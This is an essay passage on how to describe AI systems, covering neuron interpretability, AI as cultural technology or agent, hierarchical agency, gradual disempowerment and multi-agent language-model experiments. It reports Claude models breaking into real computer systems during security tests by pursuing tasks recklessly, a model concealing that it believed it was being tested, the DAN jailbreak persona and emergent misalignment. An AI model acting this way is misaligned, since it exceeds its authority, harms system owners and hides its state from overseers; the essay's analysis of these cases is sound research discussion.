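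Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain mysterious. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata offers the 90% only as a rough guide and warns that it depends on how much weak activity we count and what we regard as one job.

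In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model to zero at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

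Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by asking what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. They describe a neuron that is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the word "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

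But an older paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, finds that combinations of neurons give better explanations than single neurons in AlexNet, an early image model. Cammarata attributes the untidy neurons of another early image model to flaws in its design, so the AlexNet result may not apply to current systems. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that explanations built from a language model's neurons can be as short as those built from a sparse autoencoder's features.

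A more serious difficulty is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the deletion test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

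Both sides can therefore be right, since neurons may be meaningful parts and still be the wrong level for explaining why a model suggested robbing a bank. Similarly, each entry in a bank's ledger is readable, but nobody would explain a bank run by reading out 286,000 entries. But neurons can help to connect the levels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, including some with emergent misalignment, and found that the new behaviour reuses what neurons already did. Neurons chosen by their meaning also steered models about as well as trained methods did, although they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

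In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) notes that interpretability was supposed to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Predicting when a neuron fires on ordinary text falls short of that goal. Large laboratories have become less committed to any one level. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that a team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to using whatever methods solve a given problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now also studies models at "different levels of abstraction".

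### A technology like print, or an agent?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) argues for describing AI at the level of society. Instead of treating large models as intelligent agents, it compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A price, for example, condenses facts about supply and demand that no single trader knows, and a language model condenses an enormous amount of text. On this view, we should ask how models will change who has power and access to knowledge, as historians ask how the printing press did.

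Some of the best evidence for this view comes from research on characters. Vetter and colleagues' search suggests that the villain in a misaligned model resembles the villains in stories people wrote. Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, to give bad advice, and some of these models wrote the name of the character they were playing. One was "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character internet users had invented to get around chatbots' restrictions. GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 also reflects how often people write that number.

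The best evidence for agency comes from what models do when they have tools and a task. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Lindsey reports that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Unlike a printing press, these models represented their surroundings and chose steps towards a goal. They therefore plausibly meet List's conditions of representation, motivation and action, and the intentional stance is useful for predicting them.

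The two descriptions mostly answer different questions. Farrell and colleagues describe where a model's abilities come from and what it does to a society, while someone investigating a break-in wants to know why a particular system took a particular action. Both descriptions can fit the same thing, as with a bank, which is a social technology for pooling savings and can also be an agent. They conflict only if we add that a cultural technology can never be an agent, and the incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against that. The choice of description also depends on what we are describing. A file of weights on a disk is rather like a library, whereas a system that runs those weights in a loop, with a goal and internet access, is much more like an employee.

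### Matrix multiplication and talk of feelings

People sometimes dismiss such descriptions by saying that a language model is "only matrix multiplication". A matrix multiplication turns one list of numbers into another by taking weighted sums. If models did nothing else, their many layers would be pointless. Multiplying a list x by matrix A and then by matrix B gives

B(Ax) = (BA)x

so a single matrix, BA, could replace both. Networks avoid this by putting other operations between the multiplications, such as one that reduces most negative numbers almost to zero.

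A model's arithmetic does determine how likely each next token is. But GPT-4o performs the same kinds of arithmetic, with somewhat different numbers, before and after training on bad car advice, so a critic who calls it "only arithmetic" hasn't explained why one version recommends freelance work and the other robbery. Hartmann would have recognised the mistake of explaining a higher layer with categories too poor for it. If being "only arithmetic" ruled out goals for GPT-4o, being "only chemistry" would rule them out for the loan officer too.

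The opposite mistake is to conclude from a chatbot's fluent speech that it has a human inner life. The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026), an unsigned website, shows how easily a model's account of itself can change. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in the small model Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, according to labels that a language model assigned and no human has checked. One reply was the plainly false "I am a smallpox virus."

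The experiment doesn't prove that a model's ordinary statements about itself are false. A surgeon who stimulates a patient's brain can also cause strange reports, and we still trust what people normally tell us about their pain. But we trust people partly because they are built like us, and a chatbot would talk fluently about feelings whether or not it had any, because its training text is full of such talk.

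What a model leaves unsaid can matter as much as what it says. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Using this method, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, they also checked these cases by independent methods.

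The finding counts against both mistakes, because the model has internal states that the phrase "only arithmetic" leaves out, and its speech is an unreliable guide to them. In List's terms, the finding is evidence of awareness but not of experience.

### A proposal to give up layers

In *An Onto-Relational-Sophic Framework for Governing Synthetic Minds*, Ning and Ding (2026) reject layers for AI. They describe reality as having four dimensions: cyber (computation and data), physical, social and thinking. They call these "not layered or emergent but equiprimordial", meaning all four are equally basic and each depends on the others.

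Ning and Ding give the example of a language model that helps doctors make diagnoses. Its cyber dimension includes its architecture and training data, and its physical dimension includes the data centres and hospital terminals. Its social dimension consists of doctors' trust, regulatory approval and liability rules, and its thinking dimension includes its diagnostic reasoning and handling of uncertainty. They argue that engineers who optimise only the computation will overlook how the other dimensions affect what the system can do. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for classifying AI by its use rather than by what kind of thing it is.

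This is sensible advice for a regulator, who could otherwise approve an accurate model that doctors misuse. But it doesn't show that the four dimensions are equally basic. Cutting the power to the data centre stops the diagnostic reasoning, whereas the same computer can still run that reasoning after a regulator withdraws approval. Ning and Ding could answer that without approval it is no longer a clinical system. That is true of the service, but the reasoning still depends on the hardware, and the hardware doesn't depend on the reasoning. They also describe teams of AI agents in layers, writing that "emergent Social and Thinking dimensions arise from coordinated Cyber activity on Physical infrastructure".

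A better argument against placing AI on the ladder from matter to narratives is that AI doesn't fit the ladder's order. Stories come last on the ladder and depend on minds and societies, but a language model's character comes from stories that people had already written, and the model has no biological layer underneath it. Whether this breaks the order depends on whether we mean dependence on past causes or on present conditions. The stories helped produce the weights, but if someone deleted them all after training, the chatbot would answer as before, because its present behaviour depends on its weights, the hardware and the text it receives.

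## Does it help AI safety to treat institutions and groups of AIs as agents?

A bank that misleads its customers can use a chatbot that behaves exactly as its supplier intended, and that chatbot may constantly interact with other companies' AI systems. Most safety tests examine one system at a time, so they can miss problems that come from the institution using it or from the other AIs it interacts with. Some researchers therefore also want to study institutions and groups of AIs, and a few want to treat them as agents.

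### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit wrote *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) as a conversation with Anthropic's Claude. It starts from the observation that many agents consist of other agents, as a company consists of departments and a state of citizens. He calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents. He admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from a mere collection. In practice he applies Dennett's intentional stance by asking whether it is useful to model the collective as an agent.

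The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak launched in Prague in 2022, gives two examples of how levels can interact. In one, a movement turns its followers into cultists, which makes the movement more of an agent and the followers less so. In the other, a team and the company it belongs to, both superagents, compete for the loyalty of an employee who is part of both.

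Game theory mostly describes agents at the same level, such as two firms deciding whether to cut prices. Kulveit wants a "vertical" counterpart that describes a whole and its parts, and he sets three requirements for it:

- *The same type at every level.* If an employee is an agent in the theory, her company must be the same kind of mathematical object.
- *Enough expressive power for real situations.* The theory must be able to describe conflicts between levels, including a superagent that gains agency at its members' expense.
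- *Intention.* The objects must have something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. A company may want its staff to be more loyal, for example.

Voting theory fails the first requirement if agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract can't vote in a larger group. It also tends to describe how members' preferences combine into a collective one, but not how the collective changes its members. Market models include influence in both directions, since traders and prices affect each other, but they allow too few kinds of interaction.

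The second and more serious complaint about voting is that it takes the members' opinions as given. In List and Pettit's account, a group that keeps its judgments consistent can be an agent, and such groups can join larger ones, as states join the European Union. But their theorem has this limitation too, so it can't describe a party that changes what its members believe.

Kulveit sees more promise in *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which a brain predicts what it will sense and acts to make its predictions come true. The theory represents both goals and beliefs as predictions. It could then model a loan officer and her bank as the same type of object, each with predictions about the other.

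He expects a good theory to help with AI in two ways. First, training may leave a model with parts that pursue different objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the theory could help predict how the whole model will change as they interact. Second, it could help AI serve people whose own wishes conflict. Suppose a customer who wants both to save for a deposit and to go out every weekend asks an AI assistant to manage her money. The assistant could follow her strongest wish at the moment, or the plan she would make on reflection. Its job might also be easier if she stopped wanting one of these things, so it might start to nudge her that way. Kulveit's group thinks this pressure on people to become more consistent could be dangerous.

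Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it. He hopes for a similar unifying theory, but many subjects have scattered informal knowledge and never develop one.

### Scale-free theories

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, is looking for a *scale-free* theory of agency, one that applies equally to a part of a mind, a person and a company. His proposal, coalitional agency, treats an intelligent agent as a coalition of smaller agents with different goals. A coalition needs a way of making decisions that doesn't reward members for lying. If a company chooses between two projects by adding up how much each department says it values them, a department that doubles its figures will get its way more often.

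Ngo hopes engineers could eventually watch the subagents inside a model and detect lies by seeing which ones are active. He accepts that harmless-looking subagents might combine to produce a harmful result, but he expects even a very intelligent AI would find it hard to contort its thinking this way.

One objection is that a theory covering every scale will leave out what we most want to know. Selection doesn't explain how millions of people manage to run a country with a space programme, though it may explain some general patterns. For example, a company can plan ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt it sooner, and ants in a colony cooperate because they survive or die together.

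A toy model offered in reply to Kulveit shows what a formal theory might look like. In the model, an agent's choice has intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it better than every alternative. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss a coin. Each player's choice can have intent. For example, if the first player wants to match the second, but believes the second will somehow always do the opposite whenever she picks heads or tails, tossing is her best option.

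If we treat the pair as a single agent that controls both choices, it can pick any of the four results directly. Two tosses make all four equally likely, so the value of tossing is the average of their values, which can't be higher than the value of the best one. No goal therefore makes two tosses the pair's uniquely best choice, so the players have intent individually but not collectively. If both choose heads, the pair can have intent too.

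The model meets Kulveit's first and third requirements, since the same test applies to one player and to a group. It doesn't meet the second, because the pair can't change what its members want.

Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) argues that living things adapt more efficiently than current AI because they delegate control at every scale, from cells to ecosystems. He proves a "Law of the Stack", which states that a higher layer can adapt only if the layers below it are adaptable enough. He also applies it to governments and economies, and a rigid bureaucracy is an obvious example. The theorem is about adaptability, so it doesn't establish whether a government has goals.

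### Do the parts deserve to be called agents?

A reader of the dialogue asked Kulveit what kind of AI he had in mind, and he answered that he expects the first human-level AI to be composite in a similar way to a human mind. The reader objected that a human mind is a poor example of an agent made of agents. That view of the mind has been familiar since the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed it, but the reader thought it was more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists and not very useful. The reader expected the first human-level AI systems to have components with different abilities, but did not expect those components to be much like agents. The reader allowed that the metaphor might still lead to a useful analysis, but said it seemed an inefficient way to look for one.

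Another reply, this one to the research group's announcement, was meant to support the idea but also exposes a problem with it. We can describe a three-layer network as one agent or as three agents passing messages to one another, and the training process is identical either way. The writer thought the second description becomes informative if the layers specialise. For example, if training changed one layer only when the network helped people and another only when it manipulated them, the two layers would come to have different values. That is reasonable, but then we need evidence of specialisation before we call the layers agents. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o is a specialised part that affects behaviour on many topics, but nobody has shown that it has beliefs or plans of its own.

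The first reader also asked whether only the alignment of the agent at the top matters. Kulveit answered that "top" refers to composition, not power. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent made up of students, but it is much less of an agent than they are.

The same reader doubted that mathematics was the right tool, since economists and psychologists use it for parts of their subjects but combine many methods to understand the whole. Kulveit answered that he needs it to specify how an AI's values should change as it learns. We could tell a model in English to become less surprised by what it reads, or we could define surprise as a quantity and train the model to reduce it. He thinks the model's understanding of the word "surprise" may drift under heavy training, while the mathematical definition would stay the same. This is a good argument for precision, but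 if a precise definition of kindness were slightly wrong, more training would not correct it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to the priorities of Kulveit's group. He considers the problem between developers and a single AI far harder and more lethal than any problem between other parties. The group thinks it fairly likely that these problems interact strongly, so solving one alone would not be enough. Neither side can point to a successful prediction. The theory of hierarchical agency will remain a research programme rather than a usable tool until it predicts something about a model or an institution that simpler descriptions miss.

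### Corporations as a model for AI

Lawmakers don't have to wait for such a theory, because they have long experience with group agents, which List regards as AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic. He thinks that group agents and electronic AI systems can both leave a *responsibility gap*, in which an agent causes harm that a person would be fully responsible for if they had done the same thing, but nobody other than the agent is fully responsible.

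Suppose an AI system at a bank wrongly refuses thousands of loans. People can share the responsibility if they had one of three roles:

- *Enacting*: a manager knowingly used the system to refuse the loans.
- *Authorising*: a director or regulator approved its use.
- *Designing*: an engineer built it, or a policymaker wrote the rules it followed.

Everyone involved with an AI system may have been careful, and the system may still do something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. List therefore proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives take responsibility for it. Insurance or other assets would ensure that someone can pay for any harm. Where neither arrangement is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays even if they were not at fault.

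List would give AI systems legal rights, such as a right to sign contracts, only if this benefited people, which is the same condition he applies to companies. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" who would pay for the damage they cause. The roboticist Noel Sharkey replied that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines. List answers that making a company a legal person doesn't absolve its directors. That is true in principle, but limited liability does protect a company's owners from many of its debts, so an electronic person with few assets could let its manufacturer avoid paying for the damage it causes.

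The parallel between companies and AI systems is weaker in other respects. A company consists of people, and its judgments supervene on theirs. An AI's designers only cause it to exist, and it can keep running after they have all left. A company can also respond to moral reasons because its staff can, whereas an AI system needs its own ability to do so. In 2021 List did not claim that any system had this ability. Chatbots can now discuss the reasons for and against an action at length, but it is harder to tell whether they act on those reasons. Claude's break-ins during security tests suggest that they don't always.

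Punishment is another difference between companies and AI systems. A fine gives a company's owners a reason to change its behaviour, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody can punish a machine. List thinks that organisations are very unlikely ever to be conscious, while some future computers with brain-like structures might be. If he is right, such AI systems could have a claim to rights for their own sake that companies lack.

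The Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, asked whether AI systems could be members of group agents such as companies. If they can, a company may gradually lose the human members whose consciences it relied on.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that something like this could happen to whole societies. People influence economies, states and cultures deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they depend on people, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this dependence.

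| System | Why it serves people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms sell | AI does most of the work, and more spending goes to AI businesses |
| State | It needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | AI provides the revenue, policing and administration |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through people, so an idea that destroys its followers tends to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another |

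They support the claim about states with the example of *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them, because citizens can withhold less of the state's revenue. If a state raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue by taxing wages, a strike by half its workers costs it 40. If AI profits later provide 90 units and wages only 10, the same strike costs it 5.

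The example from culture is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then produce a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The character did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

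Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the three systems to keep one another in check. If a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money, it protects people from the economy but makes them more dependent on the state. Companies can also spend some of their profits from AI on influencing politicians and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but no longer decide much. In the worst one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI businesses outbid them.

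### Does the argument need collective agents?

Kulveit and colleagues write that individuals and institutions following "their local incentives" would be enough to cause a gradual loss of control, without any deliberate action by AI systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent causes.

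This is right for most of the argument. Suppose that AI makes loans more cheaply than loan officers can. Banks that keep their officers lose customers to banks that don't, and eventually few officers are left. The banking industry doesn't have to want this. Even the individual banks don't have to aim at profit, as Alchian observed of firms, because those with higher costs go bankrupt anyway. When Kulveit and colleagues call an economy "misaligned", they mean that it fails to satisfy what people want, which it can do without having goals.

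Some steps do involve group agents, but only ordinary ones. A company that lobbies against regulation is following a plan, and so is a state that automates its army because a rival has.

In the most extreme outcome Kulveit and colleagues imagine, a state optimises for its own survival and regards people as threats. A state that no longer depends on its citizens could neglect them without harming itself, but this doesn't explain why it would act against them. For that, it would need hostile goals of its own, officials or AI systems that had such goals, or at least competition that favoured states which treated people badly.

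We can negotiate with an agent or hold it to its promises, but if the danger comes from a dynamic, we have to change the incentives or keep institutions dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to work only temporarily, because the more profit a rule prevents, the more reason companies have to evade it.

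### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the disempowerment scenario pays too little attention to conflict. The scenario includes feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. Disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance before, including the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery in 1811–1812, the destruction of threshing machines in the 1830s, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was partly over AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform as the scenario suggests.

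Jedlička is right that a forecast should include these reactions. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and their argument implies that it will become less effective. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. The Luddites are also a weak example for Jedlička's case because, as he acknowledges, their direct impact was often short-lived. His evidence makes a smooth transition unlikely and suggests that people have a better chance of winning while their work is still needed, but it doesn't show that they would win.

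The argument may also overstate how much of our influence comes from being needed. Norway has a large oil income and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Rules and habits can therefore outlast the conditions that helped produce them. But Norway is only one country, and its government still needs human officials and soldiers, so it is limited evidence about a state that needs neither.

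### Conventions among language models

Experiments can test a narrower claim, that groups of AI systems behave in ways that tests of single systems don't reveal. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models played a naming game. The standard version had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, two random agents each picked one of ten letters. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and the instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

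All four models that Ashery and colleagues tested reached a shared convention, three of them within 15 rounds per agent. Groups of 200 agents also agreed. No agent was trying to create a convention for the group, so this is a familiar kind of weak emergence, like people settling on a greeting.

More surprisingly, populations in two of the models settled on some letters more often than others, even though individual agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters on their first move. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause of this bias using a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. After two mismatches, however, agents favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the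 time.

The collective bias therefore comes from how each agent responds to its history, not from a group mind. A test of an agent's first move can't reveal that response. A tester could find the asymmetry without running a population by giving a single agent many invented histories. But she would have to know which histories to try, and the easiest way to find out may be to let the agents interact.

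Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could overturn an established convention by always using the other letter. A large enough minority converted everyone else. In experiments with people, the threshold has been about 25%. Among the models, overturning a convention took a larger minority if populations tended to favour the established letter.

The social scientists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models had read about naming games in training and were reproducing the known result. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that such contamination doesn't rule out studying genuine group dynamics. The objection is serious for the claim that models invent conventions without knowing what the game is about. It is less convincing about the bias, since published accounts of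 the game contain no instruction to favour M over Q. The bias also matters to anyone who has to deploy such agents, whatever its origin.

### When is a group more than its members?

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asks whether a group of models has structure beyond its members. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know the group's size, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

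If ten agents' guesses must add up to 47, identical agents can never succeed. Their total is 40 when they all guess 4 and 50 when they all guess 5. They need to differ, for example with three guessing 4 and seven guessing 5. This is harder for larger groups. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of 15 had odds roughly 63% lower than a group of three.

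One of Riedl's tests compares the group's error with the individual guesses as predictors of the group's next error. If V is the group's error, Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share, and I is the information that one thing carries about another, the score is

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

A positive score means that the total predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do when we add up their information. The score can miss real structure, because if all ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times. Riedl therefore also tests pairs and triplets of agents. He compares the results with data in which he has mixed up the agents' identities or shifted their guesses in time.

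Riedl tried three sets of instructions. With only the rules of the game, the groups showed some joint structure, but the agents coordinated poorly. Giving each agent a personality made the agents consistently different. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their differences became complementary and served the goal. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes the result to show that performance improves only when a group has both differentiation and integration. It argues that developers who describe a team of AIs as more than the sum of its parts should have to show that the team passes tests like these.

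That is a sensible standard, although passing it doesn't make a team a group agent. The goal came from Riedl's instructions, and the tests measure prediction, not belief or intention. He also didn't try to show that ten agents do better than one. But a sentence in the instructions can change how a whole group behaves, so the results of a safety test on one arrangement may not apply to another that uses the same model.

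### What changes for safety decisions

Assessing the collective would change several decisions that regulators and developers now make about single systems.

| Decision | If the unit is one system | If the unit is the collective |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | One copy, often with no history | Many copies that interact and build up different histories |
| Which attacks to expect | A malicious user or prompt | Also a minority of agents that all push the same convention |
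| What to approve | The model | The model, its instructions, the other systems it works with and the people who can overrule it |
| What to monitor | Harmful outputs | Also how many important decisions people still make or can reverse |

None of these changes requires the collective to be an agent. An engineer can test a bridge under a crowd without believing the crowd has intentions. Treating a collective as an agent is more useful when it has made commitments. If outsiders complain that an AI company has broken its published safety policy, the company can pass or fail Pettit's test. They can't complain to "the AI race", because it is a pattern in what many companies and states do.

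Describing a group as a superorganism can also hide which people are responsible for what it does. Suppose a bank uses forty AI agents to assess loans. Each agent was unbiased when the bank tested it alone, but over several months the group came to refuse applicants from one district. A director had approved the system without a group test, an engineer had decided that the agents should see one another's decisions, and a manager noticed the refusals and let them continue. The bank could obscure their roles by saying that the "swarm" developed a preference nobody intended. The bank should compensate the applicants, and these three people should also answer for what they did.
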